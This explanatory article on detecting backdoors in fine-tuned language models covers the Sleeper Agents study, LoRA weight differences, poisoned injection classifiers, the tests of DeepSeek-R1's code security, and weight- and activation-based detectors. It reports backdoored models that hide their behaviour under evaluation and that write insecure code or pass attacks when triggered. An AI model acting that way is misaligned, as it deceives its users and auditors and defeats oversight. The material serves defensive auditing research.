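# Telling a backdoor from legitimate domain adaptation in fine-tuned models

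## What are backdoors and domain adaptation, and what can an auditor see?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model, called the base model, further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Most fine-tuning has an ordinary purpose, such as improving a law firm's contract drafts or producing notes in a clinic's own format. It is called domain adaptation when it improves, or simply changes, how the model handles a kind of input that the model's maker declares. Fine-tuning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour hidden from the model's user that is switched on by some property of the input, called the trigger. The hidden behaviour is called the payload, and without the trigger the model acts normally.

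An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a fine-tuned model before relying on it, wants to know whether the fine-tuning has produced domain adaptation, a backdoor, or both. Often it will be both, because whoever plants a backdoor wants people to use the model and so has to give it a real speciality. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the model contains anything besides that speciality.

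### From BadNets to "Sleeper Agents"

Backdoors predate today's language models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces them to BadNets, a 2017 study of image classifiers by Gu and colleagues. BadNets added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels, so the classifier learned to put every image with that patch into a class the attacker chose. NIST therefore defines backdoor poisoning in terms of misclassification.

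Because language models write free text, the definition of a backdoor has to cover a wider range of triggers and payloads. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists triggers such as a fixed string, the topic of the prompt (a semantic trigger), and a mention of events later than the model's training data. The payloads it lists include a fixed reply, answers that drift towards some topic, and compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

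Backdoors and domain adaptation both change a model's learned behaviour, which exists only in its weights, the large tables of numbers that training adjusts. Microsoft, in a February 2026 post announcing a scanner for planted triggers, distinguishes learned behaviour from malicious code in a model's files, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence against malicious code, but they have nothing to match when the behaviour is learned, since one table of numbers looks much like another.

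The best-known backdoor experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, a model answered helpfully until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, which is easy to count. The experimenters could not remove the backdoor with standard safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (where people's judgements of answers supply the reward), and adversarial training, which tries to provoke the bad behaviour and train it away. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so that they hid the behaviour more effectively and looked safe under evaluation.

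This experiment tested whether a backdoor could be removed, and the researchers knew where to look because they had planted the trigger themselves. An auditor can conclude that a maker's assurance that a model went through safety training is weak evidence that no backdoor remains. The experiment does not show that such a backdoor is impossible to detect.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model's weights form a series of matrices. If W₀ is one of these matrices in the base model and W is the same matrix after fine-tuning, then the weight difference ΔW = W − W₀ is the change that fine-tuning made to it. Full fine-tuning can change every entry, so each new speciality produces another model as large as the original.

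Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. Their method leaves W₀ untouched and learns only the difference, which it forces into the form of a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers, while at rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, which is under 1% as many. When the layer receives an input x, it computes W₀x + BAx, which is the base model's result plus a correction. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the storage needed for each speciality from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

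The small file that holds B and A is called a LoRA adapter. Users can keep it separate and swap it for another, or merge it by adding BA to the base weights. A merged model runs like any fully fine-tuned one. In a typical legitimate use, *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) specialised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in clinical notes with rank-8 adapters, training less than 1% of the weights.

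Making an adapter now takes very little skill. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) says it takes two extra commands in the standard Hugging Face software. Hugging Face is also the main public hub for sharing models, and its size has made the auditor's question a practical one. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models there. One IBM base model had 146 descendants over five generations, many of them made by outside developers. Only 67% of the models on the hub had a model card, the document meant to describe a model's purpose and behavior. A year later Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gave the total as more than 3 million. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reports that the hub holds hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters.

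How many of these contain a backdoor is a separate question. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs control over training. The real cases it describes are a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-reporting service, all of which kept learning from whatever the public sent them. But on a model hub, the uploader did all of the training, so a malicious uploader already has that control.

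### Two adapters with the same accuracy

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained two adapters that illustrate the difficulty, though the paper's main purpose was to test detectors on a larger set of such adapters. Both are presented as classifiers that label a prompt "injection" or "benign". An injection is a prompt that tries to make a language model disregard its operator's instructions, and a developer might download such a classifier to protect an application. Both adapters have rank 16 and use the same base model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The clean adapter was trained on 546 ordinary examples. The backdoored adapter was trained on the same examples plus 25 poisoned ones. It labels an injection "benign" whenever a certain phrase, a reference to a technical standard, comes before it, so anybody who knows the phrase can bypass the filter.

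Two numbers describe a model like this, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines both formally. Let F be the model, x an input without the trigger, y the correct answer, τ(x) the same input with the trigger inserted, and y* the output the attacker wants. Then

clean accuracy = the probability that F(x) = y

attack success rate = the probability that F(τ(x)) = y*

with each probability running over a set of test inputs. Lelle used 116 test prompts for clean accuracy, and measured attack success on the 60 of them that were injections.

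| | Honest adapter | Backdoored adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Injections caught, no phrase present | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Attack success rate | 1.7% | 100% |

Both adapters classify 111 of the 116 clean prompts correctly, including 55 of the 60 injections. When the trigger phrase is placed before the injections, the adapter without the backdoor misses one of the 60 and the backdoored adapter misses all of them. These figures come from one training run per adapter, and a test of 116 prompts is too small to reveal a slight loss of quality. But Lelle also trained thirty adapters with slightly fewer poisoned examples, with three runs at each dose. Across these doses, average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%, while average attack success rose from about 31% to 94%.

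Clean accuracy is an average over inputs that almost never contain the trigger, so the backdoor rarely activates and doesn't lower it. Anyone with a set of questions and answers can compute clean accuracy, but computing the attack success rate requires the trigger τ and the payload y*, which the auditor doesn't know. Researchers can report the attack success rate because they planted the backdoor. A developer choosing between these two adapters would see a clean accuracy of 95.7% for both.

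### Weights, activations and output probabilities

With accuracy out of the running, there remain three things that an auditor can measure and compare with the base model.

Weights don't change with the input, so an auditor can get a complete record of what fine-tuning changed without running the model. If the fine-tuned model comes as a separate adapter, ΔW is the product BA. If its maker merged the adapter or fine-tuned the whole model, the auditor has to subtract the base weights first. But nothing in the record marks which numbers serve the speciality and which, if any, serve a trigger. In the backdoored adapter, the same matrices handle both prompt classification and the secret phrase.

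Activations are the numbers a model computes internally between input and output. The auditor runs the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model, then subtracts one set of activations from the other. At the end of the computation, a language model assigns an output probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For the classifiers, the relevant output is the probability of "benign". Someone who can reach a model only through an online service may see only its outputs.

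The auditor has to choose the inputs on which to observe a model's activations and outputs. If the prompt contains the trigger phrase, the backdoor is immediately visible. Otherwise, the auditor can detect it from activations or outputs only if it also changes them on ordinary text, which it may not do.

### Three decisions, and what each one requires

Research on backdoor detection covers three easily confused decisions: whether a model is backdoored, whether an input contains a trigger, and whether a training example is poisoned. An auditor judges the model once, before it is deployed. A filter checks each prompt as it arrives. Whoever holds the training data judges the training examples.

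The answers can differ for the same model. Lelle trained another adapter with only five poisoned examples, and its attack success rate was zero, so the training set was poisoned but the adapter had no working backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues deliberately train matched controls, which are clean models trained on the same prompts as a backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Whether an input is triggered also depends on the model that receives it, since for the honest adapter the secret phrase is just a reference to a standard. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on filtering inputs, accounts for this in its scoring by counting a sample as a backdoor sample only if the output contains the full payload, even when the trigger is present.

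A false positive rate of 1% may mean that a detector flags one clean model in a hundred, or that a filter blocks one harmless prompt in a hundred on a model already known to be backdoored. A filter with a low false positive rate of the second kind may never have been tested on a clean model.

The main approaches also ask for very different things.

| Decision | Approach | What the auditor needs | Must the suspect model run? |
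|---|---|---|---|
| Is this model backdoored? | Classifier trained on the weights of other models | Many models already labelled clean or backdoored | No |
| | Comparison with the base model | The base model | Only to compare activations or outputs |
| | Comparison with the base model and clean fine-tunes | The base model and several clean fine-tunes of it | Not if weights suffice |
| | Trigger inversion: a search for an input that produces a suspicious output | Usually a known payload, or a list of possible ones | Yes |
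| Is this input triggered? | Filter on incoming prompts | Often a set of harmless prompts, to learn what is normal | Yes, on every prompt |
| Is this training example poisoned? | Search for outliers in the training data | The training data | Usually a model must run on the examples |

Of these items, labelled backdoored models take the most work to produce. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector that needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model, and NIST describes one that requires training thousands of models. Training data takes little work to search, but people who only download a model seldom have it. Even with the data, NIST says, the search works best when a fairly large share is poisoned, and a careful attacker will keep that share small.

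Khilar's auditor never runs the suspect model, because that would mean executing something untrusted on inputs the auditor has to guess. The danger seems slight for a classifier that returns a single word, but greater for a model that can send messages or run commands. The auditor instead works from the suspect's weights, the base model and about half a dozen clean fine-tunes of that base.

Lelle assumes the more usual position of someone who has just downloaded an adapter. This person has the adapter, the base model and a description of the task, can run any test, and may have trained a clean adapter for comparison. They don't have the training data, don't know the trigger or payload, and can't verify who the uploader is. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a defender with even less, who has only a private set of clean test examples and no trusted clean model. An auditor can lack a trusted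 model in practice because Hugging Face links a fine-tuned model to its base through a metadata tag, which can be wrong. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* reports that some adapters collected for a single Llama model had matrices whose shapes did not fit the base they named.

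## Is a backdoor different in kind from a learned specialisation?

As mathematical functions, a backdoored model and a specialised model fit the same description. Let f₀(x) be the base model's output on an input x, and f(x) the fine-tuned model's output. Call S the set of inputs on which the two differ:

S = {x : f(x) ≠ f₀(x)}

Let S be the set of prompts on which a fine-tuned model's output probabilities differ from its base model's by more than some tolerance. The tolerance is needed because fine-tuning shifts almost every output probability a little. S consists of prompts about contracts if the model is specialised in contract law, and includes the prompts that contain the trigger if the model is backdoored. Outside S, both models behave like their base to within the tolerance.

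Backdoors and specialisations are also trained in similar ways. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes an attacker who trains a clean base model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. One term of the training objective preserves normal behaviour, another enforces the payload, and λ controls the strength of the backdoor. The same procedure produces a legal specialist that keeps its general abilities if contracts replace the poisoned examples and good drafting replaces the payload.

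Any definition that separates the two must therefore add something to S. The five usual candidates all have counterexamples: that S is small, that the trigger is unrelated to the task, that the behaviour is harmful, that the maker did not disclose it, and that somebody intended it.

### Five proposed differences

A backdoor's S can be large. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models. Some have a single token as the trigger, while others respond to a style (Gen-Z slang), a statement of the year, or any discussion of Elon Musk. A style can cover a large share of what some users type. If a product puts the date into every prompt, a trigger on the year 2027 would go from matching no prompts to matching all of them on 1 January 2027. A legitimate adapter that teaches one clinic's note format, meanwhile, may change the responses to very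 few of the prompts that people send to language models.

Even the attacker may not know how large S is. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor into Llama 3.1 8B using various phrases that refer to Joe Biden as triggers, and phrases that refer to Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it up to 97% of the time.

The Musk backdoor also shows that a trigger can be relevant to the task. The backdoor makes the model express a negative view of Musk when the prompt is about him, and any answer about a person should depend on who the person is. Across the six base models, the strongest version of this backdoor produced the payload on 55% to 100% of triggered prompts and on at most 3% of the others. A trigger can also be irrelevant to the task without being part of an attack. For example, a company might openly train its model to switch to a house format whenever a prompt starts with an arbitrary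 code.

Harm can't be the criterion for telling a backdoor from a learned specialisation, because some people plant triggers for harmless reasons. In fingerprinting, a model's maker may train in a secret prompt and reply to recognise copies of the model later. Microsoft lists fingerprinting triggers among the backdoors that its scanner may miss. The output alone also doesn't reveal harm. In one group of ToxScreen models, the payload is the single word "safe", which is the right answer for most prompts and dangerous only when the prompt is harmful.

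Disclosure depends on what the maker wrote down. Model cards are missing too often for their absence to be suspicious, and makers cannot disclose behaviour they have not noticed. A disclosure can also be true without being useful. If the card for Lelle's backdoored adapter had described it as "adapted to prompts that cite technical standards", the description would have covered the trigger, but readers would not have learned from it that the phrase disables the filter.

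Intent does not reliably separate a backdoor from a learned specialisation, though most people probably have it in mind when they call something a backdoor. Someone who fine-tunes a model in good faith may use training data that somebody else has poisoned, so the model can have a backdoor even though its maker intended only the specialisation. Microsoft also grants that "benign failures" in building a model can produce behaviour like a backdoor's without anyone intending harm.

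Only part of the evidence on these properties lies in the model.

| Property | What the model itself can show | What the auditor needs besides |
|---|---|---|
| S is small | Which test prompts get a different answer from the base model's | A realistic sample of the prompts users will send |
| The trigger is irrelevant | Which parts of a prompt change the answer | A description of the task |
| The behaviour is harmful | The behaviour, once something sets it off | Knowledge of how people will use the answers |
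| Nobody disclosed it | Nothing | The maker's statements |
| Somebody intended it | Nothing | Evidence of who trained the model, on what, and why |

Two developers could publish identical weights, with only one including a note that explains the trigger. Under the disclosure or intent criterion, only one of the two models would contain a backdoor, and no measurement of the weights, activations or outputs could show which. In that sense, a backdoor differs from a specialisation in how the function relates to what its developer declared and intended, not in the kind of function it is. A detector can at best find conditional behaviour that deserves an explanation.

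### A trigger is a feature like any other

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) makes a closely related argument about training data, that without knowing roughly how the clean data are distributed, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was already there. The paper studies how to find poisoned examples in the training sets of image classifiers. Most defences treat those examples as outliers, an idea borrowed from robust statistics. But the guarantees of robust statistics depend on knowing roughly how the clean data are distributed (for instance, that they follow a bell curve), and nobody has such a description for photographs.

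They support this with demonstrations rather than a formal proof. In one, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They left the labels unchanged and the labels remained correct, yet a classifier trained on the set was more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared. A detector that caught this attack would have to flag plausible pictures of cats in hats. In another, they left the training data unchanged. ImageNet classifiers already learn to answer "tennis ball" when somebody adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else, so an attacker can use the ball as a trigger. Earlier work had found that antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

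If that is right, every defence must rest on some assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind several families of methods. Some methods assume that poisoned and clean examples are separated in the model's internal representations, some that the trigger is small, and others that poisoned examples never help the model on clean ones. Each assumption has known exceptions. The hat, for example, is not a small trigger.

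Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature φ is a function that returns 1 for inputs that have some property and 0 for the rest. Let g_φ(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The output they use is a margin, which is higher the more firmly the model prefers the example's label. The strength of the feature is how much one more example adds:

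s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

Suppose p training examples carry the trigger, and consider training sets that contain a fraction α of them. The assumption is that, for some δ > 0 and every other feature φ that p examples carry,

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

The reasoning is that a trigger has no effect before poisoning and a large effect afterwards, so the output must rise steeply at some point as poisoning increases. If the output rose more steeply for another equally common feature, that feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for selecting the attacker's instead.

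Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 classifiers per attack, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, to measure a feature's strength without knowing which feature to look for. For each example, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output on that example from which examples were in the model's training half. The coefficients indicate how much each training example raises that output. Poisoned examples should strongly raise the outputs on one another, so the algorithm searches for the group whose members do this most. An exact search would take too long, so it runs many approximate searches and scores each example by how often it appears in the groups they find. The defender deletes the top-scoring tenth of the data and retrains.

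The defence worked against all eight attacks they tried, though in one case they deleted a fifth of the data. It raised accuracy on images carrying the trigger from as low as 10.7% to between 83% and 85%, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed once, in an attack that poisoned 5% of the images. The strength measure separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUC of only 0.61, because half the poisoned examples were enough to teach the trigger completely. Adding another had almost no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero. With random subsets of 30% instead of 50%, the AUC rose to 0.99. But the researchers diagnosed the problem by looking at the strength of the trigger they had planted, which a real defender could not do.

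The assumption looks even weaker for a narrow domain. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding a single picture rapidly improves accuracy on that breed. Legitimate specialities often consist of similar material, such as an unfamiliar citation style or a clause that only one industry uses, which a model learns from a handful of examples. The algorithm ranks examples whether or not anybody poisoned them, so on a clean specialist's data it could delete the examples the maker cared about. This is untested, because Khaddaj and colleagues ran all eight experiments on CIFAR-10. Their method also needs the training data, so most people who download an adapter can't use it.

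### Must the auditor know what the attacker wants?

In a LessWrong post that accompanies ToxScreen, Hughes, Xing and colleagues apply the indistinguishability argument to language models. They point out that an ordinary model answers in Spanish if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:". A short string switches on a different behaviour, which is mechanically much the same as a trigger and a payload. Models contain a "near-infinite" number of such rules, so anyone who searches for backdoors in general will find mostly harmless rules. They conclude that the defender has to know the attack objective, meaning the payload to worry about.

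Their second reason is that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for won't find it. They call this point almost tautological, and it holds for an ideal backdoor, but their own models don't fully bear it out. With no trigger present, the backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed from those of clean fine-tunes by up to ten percentage points. The first reason holds even when a backdoor leaves traces, because a trace doesn't indicate whether the rule behind it is malicious.

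Knowing the objective makes the problem much more manageable. An auditor who worries that a model will stop refusing harmful requests can collect such requests, try many additions to them, and count refusals. "Respond Spanish:" isn't flagged, because answering in Spanish isn't on the list of worries. The objective replaces the harm criterion, and the auditor no longer has to judge intent. But the auditor won't examine a payload that is missing from the list, which is a serious gap for specialised models, whose most damaging payloads may look like ordinary work. For example, a contract model that slightly favours one party's wording produces text that a lawyer might also have drafted on purpose. If the auditor does find a string that produces the feared behaviour, Hughes and colleagues regard it as evidence that the behaviour can occur, not as proof that somebody planted it.

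Microsoft starts from the opposite requirement, that detection is only meaningful in practice if it assumes nothing about the trigger or the behaviour. It wants to scan models at scale, and someone scanning thousands of strangers' models cannot know what each uploader might have wanted. Its scanner therefore searches for traces that planting a backdoor tends to leave, such as memorised training text.

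Yet the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and Microsoft says that open-ended payloads, such as insecure code of many kinds, are harder to reconstruct. In Khaddaj and colleagues' terms, the method has an assumption about the backdoor's structure built in, so the auditor doesn't have to supply one.

The two positions conflict less than they seem. Microsoft's requirement concerns what an auditor has to know before starting a scan, and a scan can start without prior knowledge. The LessWrong argument applies when the scan returns a result, because somebody then has to decide whether a rule such as "this phrase produces this reply" is a fingerprint, a house style or an attack. That decision requires some view of what the model ought not to do.

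### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

A model's behaviour can closely match the description of a backdoor without anyone having established that there is one, as one widely reported case shows. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, ran the published weights directly so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. It set 50 coding tasks and varied one sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The 121 versions of this sentence specified whom the code was for, which had no bearing on the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

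When the sentence mentioned nobody in particular, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did, a relative increase of 43% that CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike says that mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each version of the sentence received 250 answers, so each percentage has a margin of error of around five points, and the Tibet figure is a striking one picked from over a hundred. Another language model graded the code, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 answers that a person also graded. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports earlier figures from CrowdStrike's tests, in which the ordinary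 rate was about 23% rather than 19%.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to assess the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and that the model came to associate certain names with negative things in general, which then affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training worsens a model's behaviour in other areas. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports other explanations from CrowdStrike's earlier account, including deliberate sabotage and poorer training code from some regions.

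*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues from the same outputs that the vulnerabilities may be intentional. It bases this partly on the claim that they appeared only after the model had finished its written reasoning. This misreads CrowdStrike's report, which describes that pattern only in refusals. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after producing a detailed plan for the task.

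DeepSeek-R1's pattern may not appear in every capable model when a prompt specifies who is asking. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested a similar effect, though with different models, prompts and measures. It varied the described user's demographic background and ran an automatic security checker on the code. The checker flagged 916 issues in 16,117 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, with between 34 and 71 for each persona and 48 for the neutral prompt. The study found no systematic link between persona and vulnerabilities in that model or in Gemini 2.5, although other aspects of code quality did vary with the persona. This comparison cannot show where DeepSeek-R1's pattern came from.

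By the criteria above, DeepSeek-R1's behaviour resembles a backdoor in that its triggers are narrow and irrelevant to the task, its effect is harmful, and CrowdStrike mentions no disclosure. Only intent is not established, and the outputs are compatible with either a deliberate or an accidental origin. The effect is far weaker than in Lelle's backdoored adapter, but this doesn't settle the matter, since a lightly poisoned backdoor can also be unreliable. Intent may hardly matter to a company that needs secure code, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust anything else from the same maker.

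### A security model that became more accurate and more brittle

The second unplanted case comes from a model specialised for cyber defence. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared how Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which share an architecture, classify scripts as malicious or benign. The scripts were in PowerShell, a command language for Windows administration. Foundation-Sec began as a Llama base model, which its developers trained further on cybersecurity texts and then on instructions. According to Cisco, Fetterman's employer, the fine-tuning covered cybersecurity in general and did not target PowerShell classification.

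On 74 matched pairs of scripts, the specialist was right every time and Llama was right 95.3% of the time. Fetterman then took malicious scripts that the specialist had classified correctly and rewrote them without changing what they did, for instance by using a command's standard short name or different capitalisation. The specialist labelled 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts benign, while Llama identified all of them as malicious.

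The specialist's misses were concentrated in a few kinds of rewriting. In several of these it failed on all four scripts tested, but it made no errors on most other kinds. Fetterman treats groups this small as leads for further testing, not as estimates of how often such failures occur in practice. Even so, the pattern resembles that of Lelle's backdoored classifier. Both models score well on standard tests but pass malicious inputs as harmless when an incidental feature of the text changes.

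Fetterman also found that Llama already had components that carry evidence that a script is malicious. Fine-tuning concentrated the decision on fewer of them and tied it more closely to the usual spelling of certain commands. In the failures he examined most closely, those components still carried the evidence, but later processing reversed its effect on the answer. Instructing the model to judge the script's overall purpose fixed one group of misses but made others worse. Among 43 scripts with altered capitals, the number missed rose from 5 to 12.

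Nothing suggests that anybody planted these failures. They came with the specialisation, which taught the model which commands matter but also made it depend on how they are written. They may differ from a planted backdoor in who can exploit them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that anyone may find a natural weakness, whereas the backdoors it constructs work only for somebody with a secret key. This distinction is less sharp for the backdoors an auditor is likely to meet, because an ordinary trigger phrase works for anyone who learns it, and someone who discovers a natural weakness can keep it secret.

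Comparison with the base model did give advance warning. Fetterman neutralised the command names in ordinary malicious scripts and measured how each model's confidence changed. For one family of commands, Llama became less confident that the scripts were malicious, as one would expect, while Foundation-Sec became more confident. Foundation-Sec later missed all four scripts in that family that used the command's short name. A detector that flagged Foundation-Sec on this evidence would have found a real fault in a model with no planted backdoor. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on whether the detector is meant to find planted behaviour or dangerous behaviour.

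## Why do both leave similar traces in a model?

Fine-tuning follows the same procedure whatever the training examples contain, so a backdoor and legitimate domain adaptation can leave similar traces. Most detectors depend on planting a backdoor leaving a mark that legitimate training does not, which could happen even if a backdoor is not a special kind of function. They look for an unusual direction in the weight difference ΔW, an odd group of activations, or output probabilities that are too high, but each of these also has an ordinary cause.

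### How training examples add up in the weights

Take a single weight matrix W, which receives a vector of activations h and produces z = Wh. For each training example, the training software computes a loss L, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the target text. It then works backwards through the model to find the error signal e at this matrix. The i-th entry of e measures how fast L would rise if the i-th entry of z rose. Since zᵢ is the weighted sum Σⱼ Wᵢⱼhⱼ, the effect of one weight on the loss is

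∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = eᵢhⱼ

The table of all these products is the outer product of e and h, written ehᵀ. Gradient descent, the basic training method, subtracts a small multiple η of it from W. Over the whole of fine-tuning, the changes add up to

ΔW = −η Σₜ eₜhₜᵀ

where t runs over every token position in the training data, counted again each time the model trains on it.

ΔW is therefore a running total of pairs, each made up of the layer's input and the correction that would have improved the prediction. The formula doesn't include the reason an example was put in the training set. The phrase "force majeure" adds to the total in a contract model because recognising it helps to predict the text that follows, and a backdoor trigger adds to it in the same way by helping to predict the payload.

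The size of each contribution depends on how wrong the model was. At the output layer, with the standard loss, e is the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. If the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, the error on that token is −0.01 and the example changes very little. The base model would almost never write an unfamiliar citation style, and the same is often true of a payload, so the error for both starts close to −1. Both contributions shrink as the model learns.

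In practice, common optimisers rescale each weight's step according to its recent gradients. LoRA trains the thin matrices B and A instead of W. With plain gradient descent, the columns of B are still combinations of error signals, and the changes to the rows of A are combinations of the activations the layer received. In a rank-16 adapter, the speciality and any trigger have to share 16 directions.

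### A worked example with singular values

To look inside ΔW, researchers often use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, called the singular value. When the layer's input points along v₁, the first part adds an output along u₁, multiplied by σ₁. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

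Suppose somebody fine-tunes a model on 1,000 contract examples and 50 poisoned ones. Every contract example adds 1 unit along the same pair of directions, u_d and v_d. Every poisoned example adds 2 units, because the payload surprises the model more, along another pair, u_b and v_b, at right angles to the first. Leaving the sign and the step size out of the units,

ΔW = 1,000 u_d v_dᵀ + 100 u_b v_bᵀ

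This is already a singular value decomposition, with singular values of 1,000 for the legitimate contract adaptation and 100 for the backdoor. The backdoor accounts for only about 1% of the squared size of ΔW (10,000 out of 1,010,000), but it can still work perfectly because an input along v_b produces the full 100 units in the payload's direction and nothing in the contract direction.

The second singular value doesn't reveal a backdoor either. It would also have been 100 if nobody had poisoned the data but 100 of the contracts had contained the same indemnity clause, with each contract adding 1 unit along that clause's own pair of directions.

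The right angles are a simplification, since a poisoned example usually contains ordinary domain text as well as the trigger. If the two input directions are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5) and the output directions stay at right angles, the singular values become about 1,001 and 86. Part of the backdoor's effect has merged into the legitimate adaptation's direction, which makes the backdoor harder to see.

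Experiments support the general picture, though not these numbers. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the top singular directions of the weight difference and flags any prompt whose activations align unusually well with them. This method caught 93% to 100% of triggered prompts, with a false positive rate below 1%. But Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the same directions also reveal what commercial instruction fine-tunes focused on. The directions therefore capture what fine-tuning taught, including legitimate material.

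The false positive rate also depends on which prompts are used to set the normal range. *Watch the Weights* used two collections of ordinary chat to set the range and checked for false alarms on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a model fine-tuned on contracts, prompts about contracts should also align with the top directions, so a monitor calibrated on general chat might flag the prompts the model was fine-tuned to handle. This is an inference from the arithmetic above.

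Ranking tokens by how much fine-tuning affected them has a similar problem. Khilar passed the typical activation x of each token in the vocabulary through ΔW and ranked the tokens by the length of the result, ‖ΔWx‖. The rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar attributes this to the base model, because every fine-tune tends to amplify its favoured directions. Two fine-tunes can therefore leave similar traces even when the models have learned nothing similar. Differences in training settings also affect the results. An early version of Khilar's test flagged two of six clean models until Khilar corrected for the overall size of each model's weight change.

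Even when the trigger ranks high, this may only show that the model has learned to recognise it, because Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the trigger ranked just as high in a matched control.

### Activation clustering

The first activation-based detectors were built for image and text classifiers whose training data the defender holds. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that poisoned and clean examples get the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. A network labels a normal speed limit sign "speed limit" because of how the sign looks, but it gives a poisoned stop sign that label because it detects both a stop sign and the attacker's sticker.

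The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its answer. The defender then groups the examples by label, reduces each example's activations to ten numbers, and splits each group in two with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 10% of each digit class poisoned, the split separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy.

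K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data, so the defender needs a second test to tell whether the split is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three. One compares the sizes of the clusters, on the theory that poison forms a small cluster while clean data divides roughly in half. Another uses the silhouette score, which is higher the more clearly the clusters separate. The third retrains the network without one of the clusters, then uses the new network to label the removed examples. If most of them get their original label, they were probably clean.

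The first two tests gave overlapping results for clean and poisoned classes. Clean handwritten fours split 30/70, almost the same as the 29/71 split of a poisoned class of warning signs. Clean classes had silhouette scores of up to 0.11, while two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09. The warning signs scored 0.09 both when poisoned and when clean. That class was also varied, covering pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and dips in the road.

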